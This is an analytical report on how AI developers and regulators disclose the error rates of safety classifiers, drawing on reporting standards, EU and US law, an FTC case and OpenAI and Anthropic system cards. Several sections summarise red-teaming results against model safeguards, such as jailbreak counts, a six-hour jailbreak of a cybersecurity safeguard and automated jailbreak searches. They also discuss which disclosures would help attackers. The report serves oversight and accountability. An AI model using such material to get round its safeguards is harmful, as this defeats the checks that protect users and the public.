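REFORMS, a checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning, covers leakage more thoroughly. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues published it in 2024 with 32 questions in eight groups. Researchers have to explain how they kept training and test data apart, how they dealt with duplicates and related items, and why each input to the model is legitimate. They also have to report uncertainty and describe the settings in which they don't expect their findings to hold. A developer could meet this last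 requirement with a sentence such as "We did not test languages other than English."

The technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2022) is the only general standard in this group that plainly covers safety classifiers, because it applies to any classifier built with machine learning. It defines the confusion matrix, the false positive rate and other basic measures, and warns that "merely reporting performance in terms of accuracy can be inappropriate" for some data. It also covers leakage, the quality of the reference labels and "channel effects", in which a model learns how the data were collected instead of what they contain. Fomin's classifiers probably did this when they learned to recognise datasets.

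The specification is weak on reporting. Most of its main clauses describe measurement methods, and the clause on reporting is less than a page long. A company could follow every method and still publish only an accuracy figure, unless that clause or a customer's contract required more.

None of these standards is legally binding. The table compares what each one requires.

| Standard | Error rates | Data splits | Uncertainty | Outside checks |
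|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Test score, but no false positive rate | None | Interval and number of runs | A third party confirms details that the developer withholds |
| GovAI's recommendations | Performance by risk category and false positive rate | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Shared benchmarks, which outsiders can also run |
| STARD and STARD-AI | All four counts | Dataset practices, in STARD-AI | Intervals and reasons for the sample size | Registration and funding, but no outside test |
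| REFORMS | Measures suited to the task, with reasons | Detailed questions on leakage | Yes | Shared code and data where possible |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Definitions of all the basic measures | Limits on leakage | Tests of statistical significance | No section on them |

### Do checklists improve reporting?

Korevaar and colleagues (2015), in *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, checked 112 articles published in leading journals in 2012 against the 25 items of the original version of STARD. The articles reported an average of 15.3 items. Earlier reviews had found averages of 11.9 for articles from 2000, before the standard existed, and 13.6 for articles from 2004.

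Reporting improved slowly, and the average article still left out nearly 40% of the items almost ten years after STARD was published. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to STARD, because journals and researchers changed in other ways over the same period.

A checklist alone would probably have less effect on AI companies than on medical researchers, because a medical journal can refuse an article that lacks a completed checklist, whereas an AI company publishes its own system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three detailed reports by leading developers each contained useful information that the others lacked, so at least some of the omissions were avoidable. Large customers and governments could take on the journal's role by asking for a completed checklist before they buy.

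### European laws on automated filters

The laws differ from the standards in two ways: most of them are binding, but they contain much less detail about measurement.

| Law or code | Binding? | Does it cover safety classifiers? | Error rates | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Yes | Filters on content that users post | Indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error | Yearly independent audits of the largest platforms |
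| EU temporary rules on detecting child sexual abuse | Yes, for companies that chose to scan under them | Detection tools in private messaging | Numbers and ratios of false positives | Supervision by data protection authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, but it is a way to meet binding duties | Safeguards of the most advanced models | No specific rates | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
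| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Safeguards against catastrophic risks | None | Developers describe their use of third parties |
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | Yes | Commercial claims about any product | None, unless the company makes a claim | None |

The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. If they use automated tools, Article 15 requires the reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language. Anthropic's two papers on its classifiers provide less than this.

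However, the Act doesn't define accuracy or error. Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that the law's purpose supports reading "accuracy" as both precision and recall, because users need protection from wrongful removal as well as from harmful content. Their reading is persuasive, but the text also allows weaker measures.

Suppose a platform's filter removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 100 of those mistakes. If the platform counts only successful appeals, it will report an error rate of 1%, although 20% of its removals were wrong. That figure would also leave out every harmful post the filter missed. The European Commission has introduced standard templates for platforms' reports. These make figures easier to find, but the figures are comparable only if platforms calculate them in the same way.

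The Act applies awkwardly to AI chatbots because it defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide. That definition would cover a classifier that screens prompts but not one that screens the model's own answers.

The EU's temporary rules on child sexual abuse material were more specific. From 2021 they allowed messaging services to scan for it despite the usual confidentiality of communications, and a 2024 amendment extended them to 3 April 2026. In return, companies that scanned had to keep errors as low as possible and publish yearly figures, including the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology.

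The rules didn't specify the denominator of the error ratio. A company that scans 100 million messages and flags 1,000, 100 of them wrongly, could report an error ratio of 10% (the share of flags that were wrong) or 0.0001% (the share of messages wrongly flagged). Both are correct, but nobody can compare two companies that use different denominators. The rules also didn't require an estimate of how much material the tools missed.

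In its first report on how the rules were working, in December 2023, the Commission found that companies had supplied incomplete data that were hard to compare. It could not reach a firm conclusion on whether the scanning was proportionate, one of the main questions the figures were supposed to help answer. The missing definition was therefore a serious flaw. A law on safety classifiers could avoid the problem by requiring the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which anyone can calculate whichever ratio they need.

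### Rules for advanced AI models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to rigorous evaluations, testing whether their safeguards work and whether people can bypass them, and in many cases using independent outside evaluators.

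The code doesn't prescribe a detection rate or a false positive rate. Developers send full reports on their models to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so the office may see error rates that the public never does. The office can also ask follow-up questions. Users who lose access because of a false alarm would learn little, as would rival developers who want to copy a safeguard.

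California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to include error rates for classifiers, and developers may redact some details.

Another part of SB 53, which may matter more for accuracy claims, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a developer's models or about how the developer manages those risks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The rule would arguably cover a claim that a classifier catches nearly all conversations about building nuclear weapons. But a developer that honestly reported a good result on a small test would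 probably not violate it, even if readers concluded more than the test supported.

### The Workado case

The clearest legal action over a classifier's accuracy relied on ordinary consumer law. Workado, a US company, sold a tool that labels text as written by a person or by AI. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of misleading consumers and said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The National Law Review reports that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

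The FTC described a case of distribution shift. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text. The 98% figure might have been right for academic text, but the claim would still have been misleading because Workado advertised it for other kinds of text too. A safety classifier tested on clear synthetic prompts and advertised for real conversations could have the same problem.

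Even the FTC's comparison of 98% with 53% omits what users most need to know, which is how the errors divide between human and AI-generated text. If half of the independent test consisted of AI-generated text, a tool with 53% accuracy could have detected all of it while wrongly flagging 94% of the human writing, or detected only 6% of it while flagging no human writing. A student whose teacher used the tool would be far more likely to be wrongly accused in the first case.

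The Commission approved a settlement of the case on 28 August 2025. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detection products only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, notify customers and, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, report on its compliance every year for four years. Evolv accepted a similar condition for claims about its weapons scanner.

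The requirement to have evidence when making a claim is useful for products that change often. If a company repeats an accuracy figure after updating its classifier, evidence about the old version may no longer support the figure. On a strict reading, the company would have to retest or state which version and date the figure applies to.

Nobody has established how much evidence is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that companies will need information about both training and testing, but considers the standards still in development. Because Workado settled, no court had to decide whether, for example, 80 benign prompts could support a claim of no false alarms. It is also unclear how far the FTC's approach extends beyond advertising. An AI company's blog post about a safeguard might count as a commercial claim if it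 influences customers, but the Workado case concerned a product sold for its accuracy.

A rule against unsupported claims also gives companies a reason to publish less. A regulator can challenge several figures when a developer reports both error rates and the size of its test, but has hardly anything to check when the developer only describes its safeguards as "robust". A duty to publish the four counts would remove the advantage of saying less.

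## What do AI developers disclose about their classifiers now?

Few laws require companies to disclose their classifiers' error rates, so the public mostly learns what companies choose to publish in their system cards and papers. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest, reports a lot of percentages, but many of them measure the model's own refusals, not the classifiers around it.

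### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate monitor made of classifiers can block the exchange if the model doesn't refuse. For biology, OpenAI scored the model's replies without the monitor. The table compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. "Dual-use" means work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The last row comes from a separate test on a fixed set of jailbreaks and includes 95% intervals.

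| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign requests not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Severe requests inside jailbreaks, resisted | 10.3% (7.4% to 13.5%) | 98.2% (96.8% to 99.5%) |

The 97.8% covers only the model, and a benign request also has to get past the monitor, so the remaining 2.2% is not a classifier's false positive rate. OpenAI calls the change from Sol a slight regression, although the share of benign requests wrongly refused doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. How much this matters depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't give with the scores. If there were 90 prompts, the difference would be a single refusal.

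Sol's results show why each layer's figures should be reported separately. Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely in the ordinary test but resisted only 10.3% of those inside jailbreaks. If a user had a working jailbreak, safety depended almost entirely on the monitor.

OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Suppose the model gives unsafe answers to 3% of dual-use requests and the monitor misses 5% of harmful content. If the failures are unrelated, 0.15% of the requests get past both, but if both tend to fail on the same requests, up to 3% do. A developer can measure the actual rate only by testing both layers on the same requests.

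SecureBio's outside test of Astra, described earlier, did cover both layers. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, well below the 97.0% and 99.8% in OpenAI's own test, even though the monitor could only add blocks. Different definitions probably explain at least part of the gap. OpenAI can count a general, harmless answer as safe, whereas SecureBio counts a response as a refusal only if it doesn't really answer the request. In its earlier test of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it doesn't count as refusals vary considerably in risk. The two sets of figures can't be compared until someone scores the same answers by both definitions.

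### From GPT-5 to Astra

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI published detection rates and precision for its two-stage biology monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked them for dangerous help.

| Stage | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biology or not | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Dangerous biology or not | 83.8% | 64.7% |

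A reader can calculate from these figures that for every 100 dangerous items in the test, the reasoning model caught about 84, missed 16 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. The false positive rate also depends on how many harmless items there were. It would be 46% if half the test was harmless, but 11% if four fifths was. OpenAI could have let readers calculate the rate by reporting the share of dangerous items in the test.

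OpenAI explained the low precision. It had put detection first, and it warned that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. It also disclosed that it had not tested the monitor again for GPT-5, because the figures came from the same classifiers in an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. (The same table gives "system reliability" above 99.9%, which presumably means that the software nearly always ran and has nothing to do with how often it was right.)

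In the card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported detection rates for cybersecurity as well as biology, and for the whole monitor instead of each stage.

| Field | Checking the prompt | Checking the response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

This is an improvement in one way, since an attacker has to beat the whole monitor. But OpenAI dropped precision from the table without adding a false positive rate, so a monitor that blocked every conversation would have scored 100% in all six cells.

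The table suggests that checking the prompt as well as the response helps more in biology than in cybersecurity. If all three rates in a row come from the same conversations, and "overall" counts a conversation as caught when either check flags it, the prompt check caught about half of the biology cases that the response check missed. In cybersecurity it caught only about 3% of the missed cases, so it added almost nothing to detection. OpenAI doesn't define "overall" precisely enough for a reader to be sure of this.

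It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI's biology monitor improved from 83.8% to 94.8% between the two cards. The first figure is for one stage and the second for the whole monitor, and the test items came from different places. The GPT-5 test included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, which makes a test harder. The GPT-5.6 test mixed three kinds of material:

- borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic
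- conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch
- synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in real traffic

Experts in biology and cybersecurity and OpenAI employees checked the examples. This is a sensible mixture, but OpenAI doesn't say how it found the cases in real traffic. If an earlier classifier picked them out, the test would contain few of the cases that classifiers tend to miss, and the measured detection rate would be too high. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the investigators' conversations to develop the monitor.

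The Astra card includes a table of the monitor's end-to-end performance and describes the test material in the same words as the GPT-5.6 card. It also repeats that card's statement that the reasoning monitor performs comparably to GPT-5.5's in offline tests. That comparison has no published baseline, because in the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI explained how the cybersecurity monitor worked but gave no error rates.

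OpenAI has been clearer about held-out data for the model's refusals. For GPT-5.5, it said that the cybersecurity test data did not overlap with the training set and that the difficult prompts it had selected did not represent ordinary use. It also reported that the model's compliance with policy on data from real traffic fell from 96.4% to 92.8%. For Astra's biology refusals, the test prompts came from "held-out synthetic data, red-teaming, and production data". It is unclear whether "held-out" applies to all three or only to the synthetic data.

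### Who attacked the safeguards, and for how long

OpenAI's cards also describe people trying to get past the safeguards. The table lists some of the tests for which OpenAI reports a result.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 people with doctorates in biology | about 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, 3 of them with practically useful information |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | 80 hours | several partial weaknesses and one possible full bypass, which made the answers much worse |
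| GPT-5 | users of Gray Swan's red-teaming platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports, based on six techniques |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 6 hours to develop the attack | one jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-6 Astra | four private organisations | not stated | no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

OpenAI's GPT-5 results also include a check of the monitor. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each of the six Gray Swan techniques and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It attributes the other two to mistakes in its grading, so by that count the monitor missed none of the 58 genuine cases. If these were 58 unrelated attacks, the miss rate could be as high as 5% by the exact version of the rule of three. But examples of the same technique are closely related, and if each technique counts once, up to 39% of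 similar techniques could get through.

The institute's finding on GPT-5.5 is the most useful in the table because it is unfavourable and specific. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. It also reported that the institute could not check whether the final setup worked, because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI had supplied. In the same card, OpenAI writes that the final setup blocked all verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns.

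OpenAI gave the four organisations that tested Astra more help than ordinary attackers get, by letting them see which part of the safeguards had blocked them. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to do more of what OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI then checked how much the model's performance fell. OpenAI doesn't disclose the cut-offs for these criteria or how many hours the teams spent. The missing hours are the more serious gap, because one team needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards and a reader can't tell how long the teams that failed against Astra tried.

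OpenAI has become more specific about automated attacks. It reports using over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips to attack GPT-5.6, and about 200,000 for one part of the work on Astra. The lower figure doesn't mean Astra got less testing, because it is a partial count and OpenAI says its methods have become more efficient. Under the best general jailbreak, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the first version of the safeguards, and none after OpenAI made changes. The search against Astra found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

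### What legitimate users can find out

The Astra card gives security professionals more information about intended blocks than about mistakes. OpenAI compared the standard safeguards with those for members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Some of the tasks involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a weakness is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these with the standard safeguards and 92% with the Daybreak Blue safeguards. For authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

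The large differences show that Astra could do this work but that the standard safeguards stop most of it. Few of these blocks would count as false positives if a false positive meant only an unintended block. Still, the differences are probably the most informative figures in the card for a defender outside the programme. Other developers with access programmes could publish the same comparison.

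Unintended blocks are harder to estimate. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned that the system may "occasionally" flag legitimate activity, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. "Occasionally" could mean one task in 50 or one in 50,000. OpenAI also expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

Anthropic has reported that under 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions are flagged, but this figure includes correct flags, as an earlier section explained. The effect of a flag also depends on the product. According to the newsletter Natural20, some of Anthropic's apps switch automatically to a weaker model, but customers who use Fable 5 through the programming interface get a blocked response unless they build a fallback themselves. Those customers can learn little from a session rate for the apps about how often their own software would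 fail.

At first, Anthropic didn't show users when some of Fable 5's safeguards were acting. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that hidden safeguards can be narrower and had allowed a quick release with "very few false positives". Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, but warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

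Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since an attacker who can see each block can adjust the next attempt. But when safeguards are hidden, users can't report wrong flags, so only the developer can check a claim of very few false positives, and Anthropic gave no number. Anthropic now asks users to report mistaken flags through its feedback tools. These reports will reveal kinds of error that the company hadn't thought of, but Anthropic can't calculate an error rate from them, because most people who see a wrong flag won't report it.

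### The disclosures side by side

The next table compares OpenAI's cards with Anthropic's two papers on Constitutional Classifiers and with HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the small open classifier by Oblakov and colleagues. For Astra, the two error rates come from SecureBio and cover both the model's refusals and the monitor's blocks.

| Item | GPT-5 card | GPT-5.6 card | GPT-6 Astra card | Anthropic's papers | HiveTraceGuard-Pro |
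|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 83.8% (second stage) | 94.8% biology, 81.6% cybersecurity | 82.9% | over 95% of attacks (2025); failures per query (2026) | several, by test set |
| False positive rate | not stated; precision 64.7% | not stated | 4.7% | 1.5% and 26% on exam questions (2025); flag rate on traffic (2026) | 4.3% to 56.3% on benign replies |
| Threshold | not stated; tuned for detection | not stated | not stated | rule for choosing it | effect of changing it |
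| Number of test items | not stated | not stated | not stated | stated | stated |
| Source of test items | past misses and borderline cases | real traffic, investigations, synthetic | the same, plus SecureBio's prompts | exam questions, real traffic, testers' attacks | public sets and the developers' own |
| Held out from development | not stated | not stated for the monitor | not stated for the monitor | yes, for attacks (2025) | one reserved set, scored once |
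| Uncertainty | not stated for the monitor | not stated for the monitor | intervals for jailbreak refusals | no intervals for failure rates (2026) | counts from which readers can calculate it |
| Results by field | biology only | biology and cybersecurity | biology and cybersecurity | two levels of chemistry (2025) | by language and type of disguise |
| Outside testing | FAR.AI and Gray Swan | none beside the monitor's figures | SecureBio and four companies | bounty testers and other experts | open to anyone |

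Without the test sizes missing from OpenAI's cards, readers can't tell how precise the reported figures are. If the 81.6% for cybersecurity came from 100 harmful cases, its 95% interval would run from about 73% to 89%. With 1,000 cases, it would be about 79% to 84%. OpenAI clearly knows how to report this uncertainty, because the Astra card gives intervals for jailbreak refusals. Their widths imply a few hundred prompts in each category.

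HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers have far fewer resources than OpenAI, yet they disclosed more about how they kept their test data separate. They also disclosed the counts behind their worst result, 56.3%, so anyone can calculate that the true rate on such replies is probably between 44% and 68%. Developers of open classifiers have an extra reason to be frank, since any user can download the classifier and check their claims. But they have less to report about real use, because they may never see the traffic that customers run through their classifiers.

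Google's closed safeguards are not in the table, but the *BioTIER* tests described earlier provide some outside evidence about them.

Developers sometimes correct their cards. In June 2026 Anthropic added a dated note to the Fable 5 card, admitting that it had described a grading change that was not yet part of the runs behind the published scores. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a configuration error. Dated notes like these would suit classifier figures especially well, because developers update classifiers without releasing a new model.

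### Three reports scored against STREAM

The most systematic study of developers' reporting covers tests of dangerous capabilities rather than classifiers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

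The three researchers had all helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them independently decided whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down why. Only one of them did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. All three then discussed any disagreements and voted when they couldn't settle one. They also sent their judgments to the companies and considered any objections. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only 23 are counted.

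The scores were low. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19. If each criterion is scored by the best practice in any of the reports, the three companies together met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including 8 fully.

This suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores.

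No report met the remaining seven criteria. The researchers draw attention to three of them:

- an example question from the test
- full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- results that would have changed the company's conclusion

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio used a harder version with several correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but not that the easier version might fail to separate the two models. Similarly, if every version of a classifier catches nearly all of an easy set of jailbreaks, the test can't show which version is better.

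The study covered reports with an unusual amount of detail, so the industry average was probably worse. STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports, and the researchers accept that other people could reasonably score some criteria differently. The researchers scored only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and left out red-teaming, so the figures a company published for its classifiers, if any, didn't affect its score.

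The reports are also more than a year old. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. OpenAI's cards partly support this for safeguards, since the later ones cover more fields and describe more kinds of attack. But despite the added detail, the GPT-5.6 card omits precision, an important measure that the GPT-5 card reported.

### Why developers leave things out

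OpenAI most often cites security as its reason for withholding information. The GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra cards each summarise a longer internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI considers these reports unsuitable for publication, partly because they could help attackers. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, though it showed them to selected outsiders.

Privacy is another reason. OpenAI lets some customers opt out of data storage, so it can't always explain to them in detail why its misalignment monitor, which watches for unauthorised actions by the model, stopped a conversation. Opting out probably also makes it harder to recheck old flags and count the mistakes, though OpenAI could still count flags as they occur.

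The researchers who applied STREAM suggest that a company may also withhold details of its capability tests because it fears that published questions will end up in training data, or because it regards its testing methods as commercially valuable. They recommend publishing one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary, and letting an outside body confirm the rest. A developer could do the same for a classifier by publishing a few harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged.

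OpenAI hasn't explained why it stopped publishing precision. One reasonable explanation could be that readers might mistake 64.7% on a deliberately difficult test for the precision on real traffic, which could be much lower or higher. But the same objection applies to the detection rates, which OpenAI still publishes. It would be better to publish both, along with the number of harmful and benign items in the test.

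Security is a weak reason to omit those numbers or the false positive rate. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a classifier blocks 2% of harmless biology questions, and could estimate the rate anyway by asking a few hundred of them.

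## What may be withheld from publication, and who should decide?

A developer can more easily justify withholding the list of prompts its classifier missed than withholding its error rates, because an attacker could reuse the prompts. Each item should therefore be judged separately. It also matters who decides, because a developer that decides alone could withhold embarrassing results by calling them dangerous.

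### What an attacker gains and a reader loses

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Cost of secrecy to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates and the four counts | Almost none | The reader can't judge the claim at all |
| Results by topic | Detection rates show where to aim; false positive rates show very little | One weak topic can hide behind a good average |
| Threshold | Little, unless the attacker can see the classifier's scores | The reader can't tell how the developer weighed missed harm against false alarms |
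| Example items | Little, after careful redaction | The reader can't tell how hard the test was |
| Full test set | Ready-made harmful prompts and, with the verdicts, a list of those that work | Nobody can reproduce the result or check the labels |
| Known failures | A working method, until the developer fixes it | The reader can't tell how serious the weaknesses were |
| Policy behind the labels | The exact line between what the system allows and blocks | The reader doesn't know what counts as an error |

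The developer can often publish part of a sensitive detail. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests overall but only 60% on one topic. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 20 attempts to get a request through at the overall rate, but only two or three on the weak topic. The developer could publish the lowest detection rate for any topic without naming the topic. Readers would then know how poorly the classifier performs on its weakest topic, but attackers would still have to find out which topic it is.

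The rule a developer used to choose the threshold is more useful to readers than the number itself, such as 0.73, which they can't interpret without seeing the scores. Anthropic published its rule for its 2025 classifiers.

The labelling policy is the hardest case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal testers who could read both the company's safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI considers a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. The card doesn't separate the effects of the two, but a detailed policy would probably help attackers too. A summary of the policy, with examples of requests that are only just permitted, would let readers judge most of the labels without revealing the whole boundary.

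### Four reasons for secrecy

Developers may have four reasons for withholding something, and each is a reason to exclude different people for a different length of time.

| Reason | Who should not see the material | When secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | People who might use it to cause harm | When the developer has fixed the weakness, or the information is widely known |
| Protecting the test from leakage | Anyone developing a classifier, including the one under test | When the evaluator retires the test |
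| User privacy | Anyone without a strong need to read the conversations | Often never, but totals can be public at once |
| Commercial interest | Competitors | When the method is out of date |

Keeping hazardous material from misuse and keeping a test secret are different reasons for withholding, but they are easy to confuse. A classifier's developer can usually be trusted with hazardous material, but it is the last company that should hold a secret test of its own classifier. An evaluator may want to keep 500 harmless chemistry questions secret so that nobody trains on them, even though they would be no use to a terrorist. A developer that cites security for withholding such questions is probably protecting the test or its investment in it, and neither is a good reason to keep them from an independent evaluator.

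Commercial interest is the weakest of the four reasons for withholding results. Specialists' time is expensive, so a company may reasonably refuse to give rivals the prompts it paid for. That doesn't justify withholding error rates, because rivals can't use them to copy the test.

If a test set has to stay secret, readers need some assurance that nobody changed it after seeing the results. The evaluator can provide this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before the test. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the string. When the evaluator later publishes the set or shows it to an auditor, anyone with the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the original, but not to judge whether the questions were good.

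An evaluator can also retire part of the test at regular intervals. With a 1,000-item test, it could publish 200 randomly chosen items and their labels each year, and write 200 replacements. If reviewers found no wrong labels among the 200, the rule of three would put the share of wrong labels in the whole set below about 1.5%. Publishing works for benign and mildly harmful items, but the evaluator would have to show the most dangerous ones to vetted reviewers instead.

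### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most specific industry proposal on secrecy is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published in March of that year. It sorts information from tests of models' biological abilities into three tiers:

- **Public.** Anyone can read it.
- **Trusted networks.** Readers include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors.
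- **Private.** Only those responsible for guarding against the risk see it, such as the developer and, where appropriate, a government agency.

Under this approach, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an "attention hazard" (alerting potential attackers to a possibility they might have overlooked). The Forum describes the tiers as preliminary thinking among its member companies.

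The Forum wrote the tiers for tests of what a model can do, not for classifiers. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to a classifier report.

| Tier | Forum's items | Equivalent items for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, models tested, safe examples, main results, limitations | Error rates and counts, false positive rates by field, rule for choosing the threshold, labellers' expertise, summary of the policy |
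| Trusted networks | Detailed threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis, ways of drawing out a model's abilities | Detection rates by named topic, full labelling policy, general descriptions of successful attacks |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Failures not yet fixed, harmful test items, training data |

The Forum puts the main results in the public tier even when they come from a private dataset, so keeping a test set secret doesn't justify withholding error rates. It also wants public reports to discuss a study's limitations, including its statistical power. By that standard, Anthropic should have disclosed that its nuclear classifier's zero false positives came from a small sample of benign prompts.

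But the tiers require very little detail in the results. The Forum's example of a main result is a model's accuracy on a benchmark, so a developer could arguably comply by announcing "96% accuracy" and nothing else. The private tier is also poorly suited to protecting tests from leakage, because the Forum lists model developers among those who may receive private datasets. Sharing the datasets with developers is reasonable if the worry is terrorism, but not if the worry is that a developer will tune its classifier to the test.

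Many experts wanted developers to publish how they draw out a model's abilities, but the Forum's members and advisers didn't reach a consensus, so those methods ended up in the second tier. The Forum does suggest that developers could publish how much effort they spent, such as the number of hours. The same should apply to attacks on a classifier. OpenAI could have published how many hours outside teams spent attacking Astra's safeguards without describing the attacks.

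### When publication depends on the result

For eight of its 18 items, the Forum makes disclosure depend on the result of the evaluation. These include the names of the models tested and the main findings, both of which would normally be public. If a test reveals an exploitable weakness, the Forum wants the finding kept private until someone fixes it. The weakness may be disclosed more widely after the fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

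Withholding some details can be justified because a report that names a model and explains how to get dangerous biological advice from it could help an attacker as soon as it is published. Researchers may also find such a weakness by accident in a study they had intended to publish.

The Forum's guidance is unclear on whether to name a model that is already on the market and has a serious, unfixed weakness. In one place, it favours naming released models because outside security experts could then help to reduce the problem. Elsewhere, it rules out naming the tested model if the results show an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

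More generally, selective publication will make classifiers look more accurate than they are. Suppose 20 developers each test a classifier. Twelve of the classifiers catch 95% of harmful items and eight catch only 70%, so the average detection rate is 85%. All 12 developers with good results publish them, but only two of the other eight do. The average published rate is then 91.4%, and one in seven published classifiers is poor, compared with two in five of all those tested.

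If a rule allowed developers to withhold bad results, readers who knew about it could treat silence as a bad sign, but they would often be wrong. Suppose six developers withheld bad results and three withheld good ones for commercial reasons. A third of the silent developers would then have good results. Readers also couldn't tell which developers were silent for security reasons. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard, recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. The rule would give a company like that a respectable excuse for withholding such data.

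Delaying every test result by a fixed period would be better than announcing that a test was run and withholding the result. If developers withhold only bad results, attackers can infer from the announcement that there is a weakness to look for. If a developer published every result 90 days after the test, good or bad, the delay would reveal nothing, and the developer would have three months to fix any weakness. If it needed longer, it could still publish the error rates on time and leave out the method of attack.

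The Forum also reports that some experts argue developers should disclose more in every category when they claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. If the model lacks the ability, the details of the test are less likely to help anyone misuse it, and outsiders need those details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

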